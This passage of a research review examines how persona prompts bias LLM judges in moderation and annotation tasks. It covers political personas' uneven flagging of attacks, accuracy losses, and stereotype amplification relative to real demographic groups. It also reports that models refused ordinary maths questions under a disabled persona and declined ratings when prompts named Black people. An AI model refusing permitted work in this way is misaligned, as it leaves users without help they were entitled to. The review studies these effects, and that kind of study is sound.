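Civelli and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa between pairs of personas to see whether those from the same corner of the compass agreed more than those from different corners. They did this for the 10,000 posts and for 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, such as communists or conservatives.

| Model | 10,000 posts, same corner | 10,000 posts, different corners | Political attacks, same corner | Political attacks, different corners |
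|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Every gap in the table is statistically significant, but the 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, enough to make even a gap of 0.01 significant. The personas' politics made little practical difference to the verdicts on general posts. The gap was much wider on political attacks, growing from 0.09 in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest.

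The researchers take this as a sign that larger models form more cohesive ideological groups. That fits the results for general posts, where agreement within a corner rises with model size. But on political attacks, agreement within a corner falls from 0.65 to 0.58, and the gap widens because agreement between corners falls even faster.

### Attacks on one's own side

The clearest bias appeared when the researchers separated the political attacks by target and compared left-wing personas with right-wing ones. They summarised the difference as an odds ratio. If left-wing personas flag a share $p_L$ of the attacks on some group and right-wing personas a share $p_R$, then

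$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_L/(1-p_L)}{p_R/(1-p_R)}$$

An odds ratio above 1 means that the left-wing personas flagged more of these attacks than the right-wing personas did, and a ratio below 1 means that they flagged fewer.

| Target of the attack | Llama-3.1-8B, OR | Qwen2.5-32B, OR | Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing personas | Llama-3.1-70B, right-wing personas | Llama-3.1-70B, OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
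| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 |
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every target, including conservatives, which a lower threshold for flagging could explain. In the two larger models, each side flagged more of the attacks on itself than the other side did. A difference in threshold cannot explain that pattern, because the side with the lower threshold would flag more attacks on every target. However, the comparison covers only three models, and Qwen2.5-32B comes from a different family, so the evidence for a link with model size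 comes mainly from one pair of Llama models.

Two gaps in the study's design limit what a moderation team can learn from the odds ratios. Human annotators had labelled all 688 posts as hateful, so the test could not show whether a persona also flags harmless criticism of its own side. The comparison also lacks a no-persona baseline, so it is unclear whether the right-wing personas became more tolerant of attacks on Democrats, the left-wing ones became less tolerant, or both.

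### How an average hides opposite errors

The figures for Llama-3.1-70B show how biases like these can disappear from an overall score. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks on Democrats and 1,000 on Republicans, and the judge flags them at the rates that Civelli and colleagues measured:

| Judge | Attacks on Democrats flagged | Attacks on Republicans flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
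| Left-wing personas | 649 | 555 | 60.2% |
| Right-wing personas | 490 | 680 | 58.5% |
| Difference (left minus right) | +159 | −125 | +1.7 points |

At least 284 of the 2,000 verdicts differ between the two judges, but the differences mostly cancel out, leaving a net gap of only 34. Overall accuracy therefore shows little effect of persona, even though the right-wing judge upheld 49% of abuse reports from Democrats and the left-wing judge upheld 65%.

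If attacks on Democrats make up a share $w$ of the test set, the difference in accuracy between the judges, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta A = 15.9\,w - 12.5\,(1-w)$$

This is zero when $w$ is about 0.44, so the same two judges would tie on one test set and differ clearly on another. On the 688 real posts, which included more attacks on the left than on the right, the left-wing personas flagged 62.8% overall and the right-wing ones 50.5%.

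Reporting results separately for each target group reveals this kind of cancellation. The test also needs harmless posts about each group, so that it catches false flags as well as missed attacks. Even without labels, a team can count how many verdicts change when it adds the persona.

### Why an earlier study found almost nothing

Eight months earlier, three of the same researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) reported that a persona's place on the political compass made almost no difference to how it classified memes. They tested 60 personas, 15 from each corner of the compass, on one image model, Idefics3, which has 8 billion parameters. Average agreement between personas (kappa) was 0.863 within a corner and 0.851 between corners. On a second dataset,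 of tweets with images, it was 0.817 and 0.806.

They then chose 20 personas from each economic extreme and stated their politics in the prompt. This changed little on the memes. On the tweets, agreement (kappa) was 0.859 among right-wing personas and 0.849 among left-wing ones, but 0.807 between the two sides. A small political split therefore appeared once the prompt named the ideology, though the researchers judged its role to be minor.

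The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The October study also ran Idefics3 on memes and found agreement of 0.863 within corners and 0.843 between them, much the same as in February. With 400 personas instead of 60, it had enough pairs for this small gap to be statistically significant. The large effects came from the larger text models and the posts attacking political groups, both new in October. The February analysis also measured only how often personas agreed, not whether they protected different targets.

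Memorisation could also explain the February result. Idefics3 classified 91% of the memes correctly in that study, against about 61% in the October study, which excluded memes the models had probably seen in training. If a model had memorised the labels, its persona would have little effect on its answers. But the February team repeated the agreement test on memes whose labels were not public and again found almost no gap (0.831 against 0.828), so memorisation probably isn't the main reason.

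Personas had similarly modest effects on more recent models' judgments of general hate speech. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 300 combinations of wording and target group for each political position. On the economic axis of the political questionnaire, which runs from −10 to 10, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 without a persona, +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.4 as a Marxist. When the models judged hate speech, the persona's political position and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.14 in the probability of "hateful". Rephrasing the instruction had an effect of 0.06 to 0.10 in all but the smallest model.

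Those figures pool ten target groups, so opposite shifts for two groups could cancel out, just as they do in overall accuracy. None of the ten is a political party or movement. The study is good evidence that a political persona does not necessarily disrupt a general hate-speech filter, but it provides little evidence about posts in which one political side attacks the other.

A model may also not adopt the politics of the persona it is given. Given an authoritarian left-wing persona, the models above the smallest size chose the left-wing direction on 74% of the economic statements, but the authoritarian direction on only 48% of the social ones, compared with 50% by chance. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, rejected "an eye for an eye" under this persona and argued for rehabilitation. A team that adds such a persona to balance its judges may get another judge with left-wing economic views and fairly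 liberal social ones.

### Reasoning towards the side's conclusion

People engage in motivated reasoning when they weigh evidence to reach a conclusion that suits them, often one their group already holds. A judge with this bias would check the statistics behind a gun-control claim more harshly when the claim went against its persona's politics. A researcher can test for this by reversing the figures in a table so that they support the opposite conclusion, then checking whether the judge reads both versions equally accurately.

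In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) reported motivated reasoning in models given traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also show it without a persona. They repeated four political experiments, originally run with 8,558 people, on ten models from five companies.

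In one experiment, people read about a US energy law and learned which parties supported it. Those who were also told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and correlated the models' average answers in each condition with the human averages. The highest Kendall's tau for any model in any experiment was 0.53, and most were far lower, so the cues did not affect the models in the same way they affected people.

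An experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes also tested some of the models with personas that specified ten attributes, including party, ideology, income and interest in politics. The answers changed but still didn't follow the human pattern, and every correlation was below 0.24.

This does not refute the finding by Dash and colleagues, because the two studies test different things. A persona can make a judge favour one side without making it respond to social pressure as a person would. Pate and colleagues themselves suggest that any motivations a model shows may depend heavily on its persona. Such a bias still matters to someone choosing a judge, even if it resembles no human bias.

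A judge without a persona isn't necessarily good at weighing arguments either. People in these experiments usually supported a policy when they found the arguments for it stronger than those against it, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments that measured this. The models' correlations were lower, ranging from 0.38 to 0.77 in one and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. Several models also declined to answer more often under some conditions than others, and only three of the ten answered enough questions in all four experiments.

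Besides affecting how models read evidence, partisan personas polarised which persuasive political messages they endorsed in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026). *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compared demographic personas' emotional reactions to true and false headlines, and found that differences by race persisted after the model was told whether a headline was true. Endorsing a message or reacting to it emotionally is not the same as judging its accuracy, but these differences between personas could directly affect a judge's scores for how persuasive or upsetting a text is.

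### Personas that should make no difference

Bias can also appear in tasks where the persona's identity is irrelevant to the answer. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas that named a race, gender, religion, disability or political allegiance. The models then answered questions from 24 datasets in subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming.

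The physically disabled persona did worst. With it, ChatGPT-3.5, the main model in the study, scored on average 33% lower than with an able-bodied persona, in relative terms (a fall from 60% to 40%, for example). When asked directly, the same model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. The religious persona scored 69% lower on college chemistry than a persona described only as "a human", which did as well as no persona.

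Many of the errors were refusals, in which the model wrote, for example, that as a physically disabled person it could not do mathematical calculations. Refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors, but less than 11% for the personas defined by politics, race or gender. The remaining errors were wrong answers, which are harder to spot in a judge because they look like ordinary verdicts rather than gaps in the data. On college mathematics questions that it answered under both personas, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

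Gupta and colleagues tried to remove the bias with instructions not to refuse, not to rely on stereotypes, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. These had little or no effect, and the last one widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Adding relevant expertise to the persona, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, worked better. This requires knowing in advance what expertise each item needs, which is feasible for a judge that marks one subject but difficult for one that grades open-ended conversations.

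The bias varied between models in 2023. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected, but it still did significantly worse on at least one dataset under 42% of the personas. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did so under all of them. Later tests have found smaller effects in some models, but no steady improvement. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours significantly changed the results on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail.

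In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), whether personas raised or lowered accuracy depended on the model. Averaged over ten personas, accuracy on questions about Igbo culture rose by 10.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini. It changed by only 0.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but fell by 8.5 points for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, partly because that model often returned an empty answer. *Invisible Influences* (2026) also found that models differ widely in how strongly personas bring out social bias. The effect was strong for GPT-4o, moderate for Claude 4.0 Sonnet and weakest for Llama 4.

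*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tests judging more directly, using personas that varied in race, gender and age. When models labelled hate speech, even the best-performing personas differed only slightly from the no-persona baseline, with accuracies such as 76.7% against 75.2%. This makes large overall losses of the kind Gupta and colleagues found seem less likely, though models could still make opposite errors for different targets without this showing in the accuracy figure. These later studies also used other personas and tasks, so we don't know whether a current judge would still do worse when assigned the persona of a physically disabled person.

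## Does a judge told to answer as a member of a group rate as that group does?

A demographic persona is supposed to change a judge's ratings, and the test is whether it brings them closer to those of the group it names. The first large study mostly measured whether the labels changed and whether they became more accurate overall, which is easier.

### From changed labels to fidelity

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, 2023) tested 17 models with profiles that combined gender, race, age, education and politics. The models labelled texts from seven datasets for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or the author's stance on an issue. For each text, the researchers compared the majority label across five profiles with the label the model gave without a profile. In the most extreme case, more than 80% of the labels changed.

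Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others. For OPT-IML, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, it rose from 27% to 35% on sentiment but fell from 57% to 52% on stances towards global warming. Five of the seven datasets had no usable profiles of their raters, so Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from the raters of another dataset. OPT-IML still gained six points on one of the five, a set of comments on news articles, and that gain cannot have come from information about the actual raters. Voting over five prompts may have helped by itself, since it evens out some of a model's erratic answers.

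The other two datasets allowed a more direct test, in which the model received a rater's own profile and had to predict that rater's label. For the two best models, the profile raised accuracy by one to four points, but accuracy stayed below 50%. Paraphrasing the instruction changed up to 35% of the labels.

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' ratings of comments and emails with the average rating each text received from men, women, Asian, Black or White raters. The human ratings came from POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 ratings from a demographically representative sample of Americans. Naming a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the models' ratings closer to that group's average. With GPT-3.5, it improved predictions of how offensive Black raters found a comment but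 worsened predictions of how polite they found an email. With GPT-4, it made no difference to the offensiveness predictions and worsened the politeness predictions. Some models often refused to give a rating, especially when the prompt named Black people, which may have affected the comparison.

Sun and colleagues used perspective-taking, in which the judge estimates a group's view instead of answering as one of its members. They asked the judge, for example, "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Beck and colleagues used similar wording, and *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asks what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. Sun and colleagues' mixed results suggest that the problems with demographic personas also arise without role-play.

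Schäfer and colleagues did use role-play, with GPT-4o and Claude on the same dataset. Adding a real rater's profile moved the models' ratings by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the task. Placebo details, such as a zodiac sign or house number, sometimes moved the ratings more. But no particular sign or number had a distinctive effect, whereas some demographic values did. For instance, Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 points for a rater aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for one over 65.

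The size of a change is therefore a poor sign that the judge has used the persona. The pattern across different personas is more informative, although it doesn't show that the judge rates as the group does either. Schäfer and colleagues measured how far each rating moved but not in which direction, so the judge's ratings could have moved either towards or away from those of the older raters.

### Whose ratings does a judge match without a persona?

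A persona has less to correct if the judge already rates as the group does. Sun and colleagues tested nine models, and all of them rated offensiveness and politeness more like White raters than like Black or Asian ones. Schäfer and colleagues found a similar gap between White and Black raters. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were about 0.2 points further from those of Black raters than from those of White ones on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness.

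The two models' offensiveness ratings were also further from those of older raters, by about 0.01 points for each year of age. Between a rater of 25 and one of 65, that adds up to 0.2 to 0.6 points, allowing for rounding, so age may matter as much as race. On politeness, the largest gap was with people who had not finished high school, but only 76 ratings came from that group. Together, these factors explained little of the distance between the models and individual raters.

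Occhipinti and colleagues examined the default perspective of many more models. They tested 23 open-weight models from five families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and eleven were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow instructions. The last was an instruction-tuned model with no public base version. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets. The researchers compared these ratings with human ratings, grouped by the raters' gender, age, race and education.

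Across the three tasks, the judges matched White and college-educated raters best. The similarity score $s$ was 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters in the base models, and 0.047 higher in the instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, these gaps equal moving 36% and 19% of the ratings by one step. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Most base models were closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

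Some of the racial gap comes from how many people of each race rated a text. Each text had six ratings on average, and often only one came from a Black or Asian rater. A single rating puts a group's whole distribution on one answer, and a judge that spreads its probabilities cannot match that well. White raters were more numerous, so their distributions were easier to match. The comparison by Sun and colleagues has a similar weakness, because an average of one or two ratings is noisier than an average of six. Schäfer and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing the model with one rater at a time.

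To correct for this, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison. The gaps in the base models shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The gaps in the instruction-tuned models also shrank, but all of these models remained closer to White raters. An instruction-tuned judge therefore seems to have a default perspective, though its distance from other groups is hard to measure.

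Which group a model matches by default also depends on the task. On offensiveness, instruction-tuned models matched White raters and Black raters almost equally well, with a gap of only 0.023, and nine of the twelve models best matched people with a high-school education or less. On politeness, all twelve best matched people with a college degree. The "White and college-educated" default is an average over three tasks, so it may not describe how a judge behaves on a new one.

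These categories come from American surveys. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models with raters from ten groups defined by gender, age and world region. For each group, they calculated the share of members who were among the quarter of raters most similar to the model, so a group with no special similarity would score 25%. Scores ranged from about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa to about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

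These figures were almost identical for all four models and for the three datasets used to profile them, so Lai and colleagues suggest that the models share a bias from their training data. But such uniform results could also mean that the measure depends very little on the model. The pattern did not hold when the researchers profiled the models on the same texts that the raters had judged. For one Llama model, the young Sub-Saharan men then scored 27%.

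### What the persona changes

Occhipinti and colleagues then gave the judges a profile with one attribute, such as race, or two, such as race and gender, and calculated the conditioning effect, $\Delta s$. Having few raters distorts this measure less, because the human ratings are the same with and without the profile.

Personas helped ten of the eleven base models, and the average effect was positive for every group, though the overall gain was small, at 0.014. Among the twelve instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, so the average effect was close to zero, but it varied by group. The persona brought these judges slightly closer to White raters, men and people with a high-school or college education. It took them further from women, Asian raters, people with graduate degrees and, above all, Black raters, for whom the average $\Delta s$ was −0.033.

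Most of the harm occurred on offensiveness:

| Persona | Average effect on instruction-tuned judges' match with the group ($\Delta s$), offensiveness |
|---|---|
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Woman | −0.035 |
| Black | −0.074 |
| Black woman | −0.087 |

The loss for Black women is equivalent to moving about 35% of the judge's ratings one step further from the women's own ratings. Adding gender to race did not make the persona more faithful to the group. On intimacy, only Black raters had a clear loss, of 0.018. On politeness, the persona caused no loss for any of these groups.

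The losses do not seem to come from a few unusual raters or models. When the researchers repeatedly resampled both, the 95% interval for Black women on offensiveness ran from −0.132 to −0.051. They also tried a second wording, an interview in which the judge's own earlier reply stated its race, age or other attributes. Under this wording, the instruction-tuned judges lost fidelity to all 16 groups, including White raters and men. Fidelity to Black raters therefore fell under both wordings, while the gains for White raters and men appeared only under the first.

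An instruction-tuned judge with no persona is usually a better choice for estimating a group's ratings than a base model with one. Without personas, the instruction-tuned models' similarity to human raters was 0.077 higher on average than the base models'. Personas helped the base models for every group, but the gain of 0.014 was much too small to close that gap.

Among the instruction-tuned judges, larger models rated texts more like people in general did, with a correlation of 0.85 between size (on a logarithmic scale) and similarity to human raters. But adding a persona was no more likely to bring a larger model closer to a particular group than a smaller one. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the effect of the persona was only 0.016.

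### Real differences and induced ones

Occhipinti and colleagues put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the gap between a group's average rating and the average of all raters with the shift the persona causes in the judge's average rating. If the judge starts near the overall human average, a faithful persona should make the gap and the shift roughly equal.

| Task | Group | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
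|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Offensiveness | Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Offensiveness | Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Politeness | White | −0.001 | +0.051 | +0.054 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 | +0.022 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 | +0.047 |
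| Politeness | Men | +0.005 | +0.020 | +0.027 |
| Politeness | Women | +0.001 | +0.009 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, by 0.052. The Black persona raised the instruction-tuned judges' ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times as much. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the woman persona raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Both are cases of stereotype amplification, because the personas shifted the judges' ratings by more than the human groups' ratings differed.

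The study had no placebo, so some of these shifts could come from adding any profile. Comparing one persona with another removes that common effect. On offensiveness, Black raters' average was 0.070 above White raters', and the two personas differed by 0.106. Women's average was 0.003 below men's, but the woman persona rated 0.043 above the man persona. The amplification remains in these comparisons, so it depends on which group the profile names. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible source, because the pattern of gains and losses differs so much between the two versions of the same models.

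Exaggerating a real difference would not necessarily reduce fidelity. A judge that started at the overall human average would be 0.052 below Black raters, and adding 0.080 would put it 0.028 above them, which is closer. Fidelity fell, which suggests that many of the judges' ratings were already too high, so that even a shift in the direction of the real difference took them further away.

The results across judges support this. On offensiveness, the more a persona raised a judge's ratings, the more fidelity the judge lost, with a correlation of −0.93. The relationship was almost as strong among judges with the same persona. The base models had also overrated offensiveness, but most personas lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to people's. The base models' gains are therefore weak evidence that they can represent particular groups. Their ratings fell by 0.070 with the White persona,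 about four times the real difference, and barely changed with the Black one.

### Why politeness improved

On politeness, by contrast, the judges rated too low, averaging 0.38 against a human average of 0.58. Almost any persona that raised their ratings therefore brought them closer to every group's ratings, whether or not it captured anything about the group it named.

The Asian persona is the clearest example. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, with a mean rating of about 0.55. The persona should have lowered the judge's ratings relative to its default, but in the instruction-tuned models it raised them by 0.029. For a judge that started at 0.38, this would still reduce the gap with the Asian raters' mean from about 0.17 to 0.14.

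Only five of the 11 profiles, each giving a race, a gender or both, moved the politeness ratings in the same direction as the real difference. The gains were also small, averaging less than 0.01 for instruction-tuned models. Adding a fixed amount to every rating would correct the same underestimate without a persona.

### Can a persona correct a gender gap?

The results on offensiveness and politeness are not fully independent, because Sun, Schäfer, Occhipinti and their colleagues all took these ratings from POPQUORN. Its raters are American and its texts are almost all in English, so a peculiarity of that sample could appear in all three studies. The most detailed study covers only open-weight models, and none of the three tests the strongest models now available.

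*The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) used 7,958 tweets that three women and three men had each labelled as sexist or not. Five models, three of them from OpenAI, labelled the same tweets. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Without a persona, every model agreed more with the women than with the men. The study then tested whether telling the models that they were male or female would correct this.

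| Judge | No persona: women | No persona: men | Female persona: women | Female persona: men | Male persona: women | Male persona: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.415 | 0.371 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.404 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4 | 0.365 | 0.325 | 0.401 | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4o | 0.228 | 0.191 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.172 |
| Mistral Small | 0.353 | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.293 |
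| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.378 | 0.345 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.382 | 0.347 |

The male persona increased agreement with men in only two models, and in Qwen the increase was just 0.002. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral agreed most with men when told to be female. The personas raised or lowered agreement with both sexes together, and the gap between agreement with women and agreement with men stayed between 0.033 and 0.044 in every version of every model.

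The men and women may not have held very different views for the models to reproduce. Women labelled 45.9% of the tweets as sexist and men 45.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may have agreed more with women because women labelled more consistently, rather than because the models had a female perspective. The prompt also defined sexist content to include tweets that only described or criticised sexism. Detailed criteria like these leave less room for a rater's own view, as Röttger and colleagues found with hate speech.

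Raters aged 18 to 22 labelled fewer tweets as sexist than older raters did. Giving GPT-4 an age persona raised its agreement with that age group, but not because it was imitating that group. Its agreement with the youngest raters rose from 0.421 without a persona to 0.455 when it was told to be 18 to 22, and to 0.463 when it was told to be over 45. GPT-4o agreed less with every age group when given the matching persona than when given none.

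### How much can a profile tell the judge?

Most of these personas name only one or two attributes, and a fuller description might work better. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested this with every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, using five open-weight models of 3 billion to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model how a person with the given attributes would rate the text, and measured agreement with weighted kappa on four of the tasks.

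The results depended heavily on the task. On toxicity, four of the five models did better with some combination of attributes than without a profile. The largest improvement highlighted in the paper was in Mistral-7B, whose kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether the rater was LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and naming the rater's race cut Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, three models did best without a profile, but naming only the rater's race raised Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256.

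The best profiles usually had one to three attributes, and the full profile was never the best. This is partly chance, since eight attributes give 255 combinations and only one is the full profile. A shorter profile would almost always score highest even if all worked equally well. For the same reason, the best combination's kappa is probably higher than it would be on new texts, as with the 1,500 personas tested at Netflix. But chance does not explain why the full profile significantly lowered agreement on toxicity for most models, so adding attributes can evidently make a judge worse.

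Personas are also limited by how weakly human ratings depend on group membership. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement about a text depends on who the raters are. In three datasets, including POPQUORN, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. Even a perfectly faithful persona based on one attribute would therefore predict an individual's rating only slightly better than the judge would without a persona.

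The models' results match this expectation. Wang and colleagues prompted nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict whether a particular rater would find a text offensive. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive labels, was 58.7% without the rater's profile and 58.9% with it. The profile helped more when the researchers averaged the predictions, because averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals:

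| Predictions averaged over | Squared error without profiles | Squared error with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Members of one group | 0.263 | 0.230 |
| All raters of a text | 0.191 | 0.132 |

This result supports personas more than those of Occhipinti and colleagues do, but the gain may not come from knowledge of the groups. It was largest for all raters together, where differences between groups partly cancel out. Without profiles, the models overestimated agreement. They predicted that 37.1% of the texts would offend fewer than 10% of people, but only 16.8% did. With profiles, they predicted this for 26.9% of the texts.

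Some of the gain may also come simply from having varied answers. A judge that sees only the text is likely to give the same yes or no for every rater, so its average will be close to 0 or 1. Different profiles produce a mixture of answers and an average in between, which usually reduces the squared error on texts that divide people. Placebo profiles might have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues prompted models to estimate the general reaction first and then state whether the particular rater would be more or less likely to take offence. This let them look at group differences separately. Given only a profile, the models predicted no difference for the vast majority of raters. Also telling them to reason about how someone with that background might react to the text made them better at identifying which groups tend to take more offence. But they remained poor at recognising when a particular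 text would affect a group unusually, and in those cases they predicted the direction of the difference less than four percentage points better than chance.

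## Why do demographic personas produce stereotyped ratings?

In the experiment by Occhipinti and colleagues, women rated the comments no more offensive than other raters did, yet the woman persona raised the instruction-tuned judges' offensiveness ratings. A lack of useful information in the persona doesn't explain this increase, because the judges could have left their ratings unchanged. An explanation must therefore account for both why personas help so little and why they change ratings where the real groups barely differ.

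### How much does a label reveal about a rating?

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much a persona could help in principle. They fitted the same regression to ten datasets of subjective ratings:

$$y_{ij} = \beta \cdot x_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of text $i$, $x_j$ lists the rater's attributes, $u_i$ is the effect of the text, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The share of variance that the attributes explain is

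$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\beta \cdot x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta \cdot x) + \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

| What people rated or chose | Variance explained by the person's attributes | Variance explained by attributes and text together |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability (volunteers in 87 countries) | 0.5% | 51.3% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 45.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 31.9% |
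| Irony | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| Toxicity (largest dataset) | 10.6% | 34.9% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | – |

The toxicity and voting data also recorded people's attitudes and behaviour, so those two figures overstate what demographics alone could explain. For offensiveness, a judge given every comment's average rating could use the attributes to cut its remaining squared error by only about 4%. The regression omits interactions between attributes, so the true maximum may be somewhat higher.

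When Hu and Collier put raters' attributes into prompts for six large models, the average change in kappa on four datasets ranged from −0.01 to +0.04. One model, the base model Llama-2-70b, improved far more than the attributes could explain. Its answers predicted 17% of the variance in toxicity ratings without the attributes and 40% with them, on a dataset where the attributes accounted for about 3%. Most of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps from a longer prompt that made the task clearer. Some of the benefit that personas bring to base models may come from the same source.

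A second experiment varied how informative the attributes were. The models predicted 600 people's answers to 21 questions from a US election survey, using two sets of attributes for each question. The persona-prompted models were more accurate when the attributes better predicted the answers in a regression, and one of the best models captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained. But when the attributes explained less than 10% of the variance, as they do in most rating tasks, the models often captured none of it.

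This is good evidence that weak labels limit what a persona can add. It doesn't explain why judges exaggerate, because weak information should change a rating only slightly. Some models' ratings do change that little. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), a 15.7-year difference in the persona's age changed models' moral ratings by at most 0.22 scale points, and usually by less than 0.10.

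### How reliable are the measured group differences?

A persona might also look stereotyped because the human ratings don't accurately reflect how the groups differ. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) compared two models, without personas, with 219,359 human ratings of offensive or hateful language from five datasets. The models consistently matched Black raters less well than White raters, but only when the researchers averaged each group's ratings. No other demographic gap was consistent. For example, the models matched women better than men in four datasets and men better than women in the fifth. In POPQUORN, the source of the offensiveness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, the gender that the models matched better depended on how the researchers resampled the data.

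Alipour and colleagues then modelled the chance that a model and a rater chose exactly the same label. Knowing only the dataset and the rater's gender and ethnicity gave a pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes, of 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added the following factors:

- difficulty, or how widely the raters of a text disagreed;
- sensitivity, or how high a rater's label ranked among all the labels for that text;
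- how closely the rater agreed with others of the same gender and ethnicity;
- the offensiveness label itself, since the models tend to call texts offensive.

A rise of two standard deviations in difficulty lowered the odds of a match by 83%, while being Black rather than White lowered them by 11%. This comparison overstates the effect of difficulty because difficulty is measured from the same ratings the model is supposed to match. When raters disagree, no single label can match them all. The added factors also did not explain the racial gap, which grew from 7% to 11% when they were included.

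These results are a reason for caution about small group differences. The offensiveness ratings in the persona experiment came from 251 people, and another sample might show a larger gap between women and men. But sampling error in the human data cannot explain why a model judge gives higher ratings when prompted to be a woman, because that shift does not depend on the human ratings.

### Text about a group and text by its members

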